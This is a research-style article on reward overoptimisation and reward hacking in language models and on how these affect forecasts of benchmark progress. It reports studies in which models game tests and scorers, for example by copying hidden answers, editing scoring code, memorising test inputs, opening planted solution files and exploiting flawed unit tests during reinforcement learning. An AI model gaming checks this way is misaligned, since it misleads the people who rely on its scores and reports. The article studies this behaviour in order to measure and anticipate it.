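Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a higher KL divergence. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model also raise the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while some very small changes affect behaviour a lot. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

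The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the rewards and later reached a higher peak. The differences between methods make it hard to apply the formulas to AI progress over several years. Developers have changed their training methods repeatedly, so their models could not be placed on a single KL axis even if they published the figures.

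Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimise more, although larger models might be expected to find a proxy's flaws sooner. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both models' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The comparison covered only two sizes, however, and the results of later experiments contradict this finding.

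Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models using rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. During training, GPT-4o-mini checked whether each answer met its criteria. At each stage, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously judged unmet. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. It rose by about 25 percentage points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the 2022 result.

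The checker made much more difference. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, did the checking, the panel rejected between 15 and 21% of newly credited medical criteria, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on a harder version of that test. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

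However, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger models can peak sooner. They trained models to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and took gold ratings from a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. Over about 460 training steps, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end, the 4-billion one at around step 320 and the 8-billion one at around step 130. When the training judge answered without reasoning first, larger models reached higher gold ratings. The 8-billion model may have peaked early only because it changed more with each step, since steps are no better than KL divergence as a common unit of pressure. But forecasters shouldn't assume that the turning point stays the same as models grow.

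### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, train a language model without a separate reward model. They adjust it so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation even without a separate proxy to exploit. They used all three methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

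This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models that could diverge furthest often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. For DPO and SLiC, the model's accuracy on the preference pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate, so a developer tracking that accuracy wouldn't have noticed when the win rate peaked.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the preference data covering only a few of the possible answers. Suppose the data contain just two labels, one ranking answer 1 above answer 2 and the other ranking them the opposite way. The training loss depends only on how likely the model is to give one of these answers relative to the other, so it is equally low whether the model gives each half the time or always gives a third answer that nobody has rated.

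The smallest models overoptimised most. This need not contradict the finding that model size made no difference, because in these methods the language model also serves as the proxy, and smaller proxies did worse in the 2022 experiment too.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. That hardly matters within the data, but it can matter a great deal beyond them. This table extends the invented example with a logarithmic curve chosen to agree with the best-of-n curve at d = 1 and d = 2.5:

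| d | Straight line | d(1 − 0.2d) | d(0.8 − 0.327 log d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.37 |

Between d = 1 and d = 2.5, the two curves differ by at most about 0.06, which ordinary noise could easily hide. At d = 5, one has lost its entire gain, while the other has only just passed its peak. A forecaster who knows that the gold reward will eventually fall can still be badly wrong about how far.

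### How much the preference data can support

In the 2022 experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More data helped after that, but a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a formula for this. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

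√min(log M, K)

So the smaller of log M and K limits the gain. They derive this from a simple model in which there is a large pool of possible answers, with gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. The developer sees the results of M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and then picks answers. The expected gain over the starting model can't exceed:

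σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives separate bounds on the gain from the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other answers, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the developer finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

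Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of this limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and one answer in a hundred is relevant. A thousand comparisons then allow a gain of at most about 2.5, and a million allow about 4.5, but a KL budget of 2 limits the gain to 2 in both cases. They recommend increasing the KL budget K in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

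However, the theorem does not imply a downturn. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the best estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons. Selecting answers by this score doesn't make it overestimate their gold reward on average, so extra pressure stops helping but does no harm. The theorem therefore limits how high the peak can be, and any fall after the peak must come from flaws in real reward models that the theorem leaves out.

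The experiments tested the part of the formula that involves M. The gold reward came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 600 answers, which were grouped into 300 pairs for comparison. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose one of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and its highest average gold reward at any value of n was recorded.

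Without label noise, a linear function of √log M fitted these peaks with an R-squared of 97 to 99%, using ten proxies in each fit. For the smallest proxies, the R-squared was 99%, compared with 80% for a function of √M and 57% for a function of M. Reweighting the answers by their proxy scores, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning, gave almost the same results as picking the best one. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the R-squared fell to about 95 or 96%.

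These fits are impressive, but they don't establish which formula is right. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root did almost as well on clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better on noisy ones. The square root had a statistically clear advantage only for the two larger proxy sizes with clean labels. When extended from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, the formula with the square root predicts a further gain about 85% as large as the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the formula without it predicts one about 111% as large.

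Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that they neither trained a policy nor used human preferences. Gold rewards for individual prompts were also somewhat skewed, whereas the theorem assumes they are normally distributed. They added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the fit doesn't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They also used the gold reward to find the best n, which a developer can't do in practice.

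Developers also can't count on the gold reward rising before it falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports best-of-n experiments with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The decline was worse when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels, and in some cases the gold reward fell from the start.

If developers do manage to stop near the peak, a hump within one training run is not a reason to predict a hump in the trend across generations of models. Suppose they collect ten times as many comparisons for each generation. As M goes from 10,000 to 10 million, √log M goes from 3.0 to 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0. The target would rise with each generation, and its growth would slow only gently, even though optimising any one of these models further would have made it worse.

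### When the gold reward is wrong

In all these experiments the gold reward is itself a model's judgement. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, one small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and among 30,000 it scored a sentence about potholes highest. The gold reward rose from 0.48 to 0.55, which counts as an improvement even though a sponge is the riddle's usual answer. This is only one example, but they also state that their experiment does not model any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want.

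This matters most if the two reward models make the same mistakes. If the proxy overstates an answer's quality by 10 points and the gold model overstates it by 6, the experiment will show a gap of only 4 points. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, and their proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so the gaps they measured could well be too small.

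Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared simulated judges with real people. They found overoptimisation when they used human preferences, and also when they used a mixture of 13 simulated annotators whose labels they flipped a quarter of the time. They did not find it when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the preferences, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%). A simulated judge can therefore match people well on ordinary answers and still fail to reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human preferences.

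The gold judge in the story-writing experiment agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. In seven of eight comparisons, it rated writers trained by judges that answered without reasoning above writers trained by judges that reasoned first. But when Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger judge compare some of the stories, it preferred those by writers trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of the runs that the gold judge rated highly, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

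Even a panel of strong judges can miss a decline if its instructions are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger checker, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Forecasters therefore can't apply the values of a and b from these experiments to benchmark trends. They would need to measure the target themselves at several levels of optimisation pressure, using a method that doesn't share the benchmark's faults. Even then, the curve might not hold for more capable models. Gao and colleagues consider their models too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warn that the scaling laws may break down once models can.

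## Experiments on when models begin to exploit a scoring rule

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted bend gradually, so a forecaster who measures the target often enough can anticipate a decline. Reward hacking can start more suddenly, because a model first has to find a flaw in the scoring rule. Forecasters want to know whether models exploit such flaws more or less often as the models improve, and whether anyone can predict when the exploitation will start.

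In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied how capability affects reinforcement learning agents trained on flawed proxy rewards in simulated environments. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks, their training time, how finely they could control their actions, and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

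In one simulation, the agent drove a car trying to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped before merging, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time, because one car was stuck.

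Once agents passed a certain level of capability, they sometimes switched strategy abruptly, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and his colleagues called these shifts phase transitions and warned that they make AI systems hard to monitor. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller agents would have predicted that larger ones would do better still. These were small agents trained from scratch, though, so the levels at which they switched can't be applied to language models.

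### How often language models take shortcuts

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The set-up copies a common practice in evaluations, which is to leave scoring scripts and related files where the model can read them. A program checked the logs of each run for shortcuts, such as taking answers from a nearby file, changing the scoring code or making up an intermediate result. A separate grader checked the final answers on hidden data. Each job also came in a harder version, with more data, tighter limits and decoys but the same available shortcuts. Here are six of the 13 models:

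| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard jobs | Exploit rate, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% interval for the exploit rate was 0.1 to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of jobs. But everything about their later training differs, so Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning and doesn't claim to have isolated its effect.

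At the other three companies too, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. Anthropic's rate rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for the two later models, so the pattern isn't a trend over time. Ability also explains little of the variation, since success rates and exploit rates have a correlation of only about 0.26 across the 13 models. The two most successful models, Opus 4.5 and o3, are near opposite ends of the exploit ranking.

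All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder jobs, where a successful honest solution typically needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. Chance could explain the rise for Opus 4.5 alone, because its interval on the standard jobs already reached 1.3%, but it is very unlikely to explain the pattern across all the models. Difficulty also changes comparisons between models. R1-Zero exploited flaws about 23 times as often as V3 on the standard jobs, but less than six times as often on the harder ones.

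Thaman also linked jobs into chains, where each job needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates rose slowly up to a length of four, then jumped at five. Some of the rise occurs because a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. If the jobs were independent, a rate of just 1.7% per job would produce the average rate of 8.1% at length five. But that can't explain a sudden jump between four and five. The model was unchanged, and the jump came from the structure of the task. The fifth job is the first one graded against data that the model can't see, so the model can no longer check its own work.

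### Stronger models with smaller gaps

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a trend in the other direction. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

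Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. MMLU is a coarse measure now that leading models have such similar scores.

When every visible score is near 100%, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score. So finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is close to finding that their programs pass more hidden tests. Some of the failures were blatant, including a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an honest, mediocre programmer whose features didn't work together would also have a gap, so the gap alone can't be used to distinguish exploiting the tests from programming poorly.

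A forecaster may not need to tell them apart, since the visible score overstates how well the program works in either case. But the visible scores are saturated, so extending their trend will give too pessimistic a forecast if hidden scores keep rising.

The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 8 points per doubling, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. If evaluators double the length of their tasks with every generation of models, each generation must improve enough to remove about 8 points just to keep the 90th percentile from rising.

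When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs, the gap never disappeared, and in several settings the worst gaps widened.

### Planting the flaws on purpose

Finding every shortcut in a log is hard, so Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws that a program can monitor. They had 12 models play text games such as Wordle, with access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the file system held a hidden solution, source code with a bug, or a file that let a player read or alter an opponent's instructions.

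Average exploit rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates correlated at about 0.33 with how often the models won without cheating, and at only 0.08 with the weakest model excluded. Ability therefore again explains little of the difference between models. For most models and games, exploit rates rose as the researchers made the games harder.

How often a model cheated depended heavily on the kind of flaw. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of its trials. OpenAI's o3 read hidden solutions in 29% of its trials but never read an opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 did so in 60%. In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often played several games before their first exploit, so a test with only one game would have missed many of these cases. After the first exploit,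 they nearly always cheated again.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did the same with more realistic work, adding a folder of solutions and tests to 89 programming and command-line tasks. This table gives the share of tasks on which each model opened or altered the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests |
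|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate of cheating for four of the models but raised it for Gemini. The specific instruction worked much better, but an evaluator can give it only after finding the flaw. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition.

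These rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, since the monitor ignores any flaw the researchers didn't plant. The rates may still overstate dishonesty. In one run without a warning, the monitor counted a hack even though Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that the folder should not be explored, but the wording they print only explains what the files are for.

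With the general warning in place, models cheated more often on harder tasks. Half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of a run, and most in the first half. This timing suggests that cheating more often followed a look around the file system before starting than it followed failed attempts to do the task honestly.

### Why the trends conflict

Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, they cheated on at most 2%. The models' ranking also varied, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often of the four on the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. How often a model cheats can therefore depend heavily on the opportunities it gets.

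Definitions differ as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a strict one, under which reward hacking happens only when optimising the proxy lowers true performance. Suppose a developer trains a model further, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests passed | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden tests passed | 60% | 80% |
| Runs with a logged shortcut | 1% | 10% |

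The change in reward hacking can be correctly described in three ways, depending on the measure or definition used. It has halved, from 40 points to 20, by the measure that Zhao and colleagues use, and risen tenfold by Thaman's. There has been no reward hacking under the strict definition, because true performance went up.

A model can take a shortcut without inflating its score. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When the file was out of reach, it solved the task without copying. Closing the main loopholes across the benchmark cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. The hidden grader had already rejected shortcuts that led to wrong answers. With a weaker grader, the same exploit rate could have inflated the score much more.

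In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) separate four kinds of reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, interfering with the environment a program runs in, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. They argue that these "should not be pooled into one rate", and they decline to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. They want reports to state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed.

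The warning is well founded, because an average over these benchmarks would mostly reflect which ones the averager had picked. But the studies do agree on one thing. Exploitation or the gap increased with the difficulty or length of the task in all four, even though they measured it differently:

| Study | What it counts | As models improve | As tasks get harder or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Logged shortcuts | No clear trend; higher with more reinforcement learning | Rises |
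| Zhao and colleagues | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Falls | Rises |
| Roth and colleagues, games | Use of planted flaws | No clear trend | Rises for most models |
| Roth and colleagues, terminal tasks | Access to planted files | Too few models to tell | Rises |

That agreement matters for forecasts because evaluators replace easy tests with harder ones as models improve. Exploit rates could fall on every fixed test and still rise on the tests in use at the time.

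### A warning sign during training

If hacking can start suddenly, a measurement that changes beforehand would help. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) propose one called PRIME in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models on programming-contest problems, and the reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known flaws. A complete set of tests provided the gold reward. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the flawed set but less than 10% of those in the complete set.

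In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The hack rate did not rise to 25% and stay there until about step 164, and it later levelled off near 65%. The gold pass rate therefore started to fall well before outright hacking was common, as the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only part of the complete set.

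Beigi and colleagues computed the PRIME score from a fixed set of answers that pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones. At each stage of training, they showed the model each answer and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw would let it through. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The score is the share of answers for which all three replies earned at least 4.

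The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached a sustained 25%. The researchers call 0.35 a descriptive threshold, though they say nearby values give the same order of events. The 40-step lead therefore describes these runs and was not tested on new ones.

They provide better evidence by comparing PRIME with an obvious baseline, the current hack rate. They sorted 200 saved copies of models by both measures and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

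| Current hack rate | PRIME score | Hack rate 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Low | 5% |
| Below 5% | High | 37% |
| 15 to 30% | Low | 25% |

A forecaster who knew only the current hack rate would have thought the model in the last row more dangerous than the one in the second row. But copies of a model saved during the same run resemble one another, so 200 of them provide much less information than 200 separate runs would.

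Beigi and colleagues then copied a model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. An evaluator who tested the model just before the flawed tests returned would have found almost no hacking.

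Fixing two of the three flaws also had a limited effect, because the model's hacking shifted to the third. But a random reward brought the score back down to about 0.15, so what the model had learned wasn't permanent.

The experiments tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from three families, but only on programming tasks with known flaws. Computing the score requires repeated access to a model during training and a collection of answers that exploit the flaws. A developer could arrange both, at least for the flaws it knows about, but an outside forecaster usually has neither.

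### Predicting the start before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict before training begins when the onset of hacking will occur. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers are hacks.

How often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict when it will reach the onset, because a model with the same starting point reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that found the initial rate informative, but in their own runs a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach the onset.

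The number of answers per problem matters partly because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a hack. With 16 problems per step and 16 answers to each, the chance of at least one hack in a given step is about 23%. With 64 answers to each problem, it is about 64%. The model will probably find the exploit sooner in the second case, even though it starts with the same hack rate in both.

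SimHack is a simulator that ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it tracks the probability that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws some answers at random from these probabilities and then updates them, roughly as follows:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β adds new tendencies. Both depend on the answers the model has just sampled, including answers to other problems, so a hack that is rewarded on one problem can spread to the rest. The researchers estimate α and β from real training runs, then simulate a new training recipe 100 times to get a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

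In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then sampled a 4-billion-parameter model's answers before training and used the simulator to predict when that model would begin to exploit the scoring rule under each of eight recipes. The baseline was compute-intensive because it required ten real runs for each recipe, five to make a prediction and five to test it.

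| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting an early onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation of a recipe can predict the onset of exploitation better than real runs of that recipe can. Onsets vary so much between identical runs that the median of five poorly predicts the next five, and on one recipe it was off by 45% on average. The simulator avoids some of this noise by combining information from ten runs.

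SimHack's advantage is smaller for early onsets, where a cautious developer would most want it. On one of the eight recipes, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of the runs reached the onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

Deng and colleagues also put the simulator to a harder test by using it to choose the order of training problems. They picked four orderings that it predicted would delay hacking, then trained real models on them. On average, hacking began 97% later than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

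The method needs little enough computing to be practical. The ten small runs took about 133 hours on one high-end graphics chip, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Excluding the initial sampling, the simulator takes less computing than running the larger model for each recipe when a developer wants to compare three or more.

These results are far from sufficient for forecasting AI progress. The larger model was less than seven times the size of the smaller one, and both are tiny compared with leading models. The simulator also assumes that the pool of problems stays the same and that the researchers can already detect the flaw. It predicts a step within one training run, not a change between model generations.

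### From a low rate today to a forecast

A low exploit rate is useful evidence that cheating inflates a model's current scores only slightly. If every exploit leaves a trace in the logs and a model cheats on 1% of attempts, cheating can't raise its measured success rate by more than one percentage point. A low rate is much weaker evidence about future scores, partly because the inflation depends on how often the model would have failed without cheating.

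Suppose a model cheats on 14% of tasks, the scorer marks all of those tasks as solved, and the model would have solved 80% of them honestly. Its score is then too high by 20% of 14%, or 2.8 points. If the model cheats on 22% of tasks in a harder test and would have solved only 40% of them honestly, its score is too high by 60% of 22%, or 13.2 points. The inflation is nearly five times as large, although the cheating rate rose by only about half.

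A low rate can also hide a growing ability to cheat. The rate is the share of tasks in which a model finds a flaw, multiplied by how often it exploits the flaws it finds. For example, if one generation finds flaws in 10% of tasks and exploits half of them, its rate is 5%. If the next finds flaws in 40% of tasks but exploits only 5% of them, because it was trained not to cheat, its rate is 2%. If a harder test or a change in training then leads it to exploit half of them again, the rate will jump to 20%. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained on complete tests and then returned to flawed ones behaved much like this.

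A low rate of exploitation today doesn't justify forecasting a low rate later, unless the tasks, the available loopholes and the training will all stay roughly the same. It doesn't justify forecasting a high rate either, because developers can close loopholes and train models not to use them. Anthropic's models went from 3.9% to zero on Thaman's standard jobs while becoming more successful. A forecaster who must give a number would do better to start from the rate on the hardest tasks available, since those are closest to the tests that later models will face.

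## Test scores of language models over time

On most question-and-answer tests, a model has no access to the answer key or anything else it could tamper with. Optimisation pressure comes mainly from developers, who choose the training data and decide which versions and scores to publish.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Before language models, people worried mostly about reused test sets. By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing the settings that scored best on the same pictures, which selects partly for luck. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. They drew new pictures from the original sources, gave the labellers the original instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

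Every model did worse on the new pictures, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the later ones lost no more than the early ones. The best model on the original ImageNet test scored 26.4 points higher than AlexNet, an early neural network, on the old pictures (82.9% against 56.5%) and 28.2 points higher on the new ones (72.2% against 44.0%).

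If researchers had been fitting their models to the original test pictures, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on new ones, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original levels. A forecaster who extended the old ImageNet trend would have overestimated accuracy on the new pictures but got the rate of improvement about right.

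The comparison of slopes depends on the scale. Strong models have little room left to improve on an easy test, so each further point is harder to gain. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, allow for this. On that scale, the gain between the same two models is about 9% smaller on the new pictures than on the old. Reuse of the old pictures may therefore have exaggerated progress slightly, but far less than the official fuel tests did, where well under half of the measured improvement appeared on the road.

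This is only partly reassuring about language models. ImageNet came with its own training set, so competitors trained on much the same data. But developers of language models choose their own training text, and some of it resembles the test much more than the rest.

### Practising the task

Developers can use knowledge of a test during training without using the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer may add worked instructions to the training text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results.

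They tested 56 base models (models that nobody had yet tuned for chat) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. Then they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in the main training run, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Moving the date dividing older from newer models to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

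The newer models' lead could come from better design, better data or more training on questions like those in the tests. To find out, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model a little further on the same questions. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Many older models improved a great deal, including some that had scored no better than guessing. The newer models gained comparatively little, and their lead disappeared.

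The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a separate analysis, the advantage that practice can't explain is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). So perhaps 6 of the 19 points on GSM8K could still have come from something other than practice.

The researchers also checked, for MMLU, whether the extra training had suited older models better, since the standard settings made several of the newer ones worse and those had to be trained more gently. They gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models alone. The newer models' lead moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

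The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse by giving practice to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Giving both groups further practice removed that lead too.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions, and a model that had memorised the answers should have benefited in either format. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with four listed options, as in MMLU, newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. When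 the researchers scored MMLU by probability, the lead disappeared.

So the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives independent evidence that knowing a fact and answering a multiple-choice question about it are separate skills. It reports that completing a sentence with a fact became possible after about 70,000 training steps, but picking the fact from a list only after about 99,000.

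### Why practice isn't fraud

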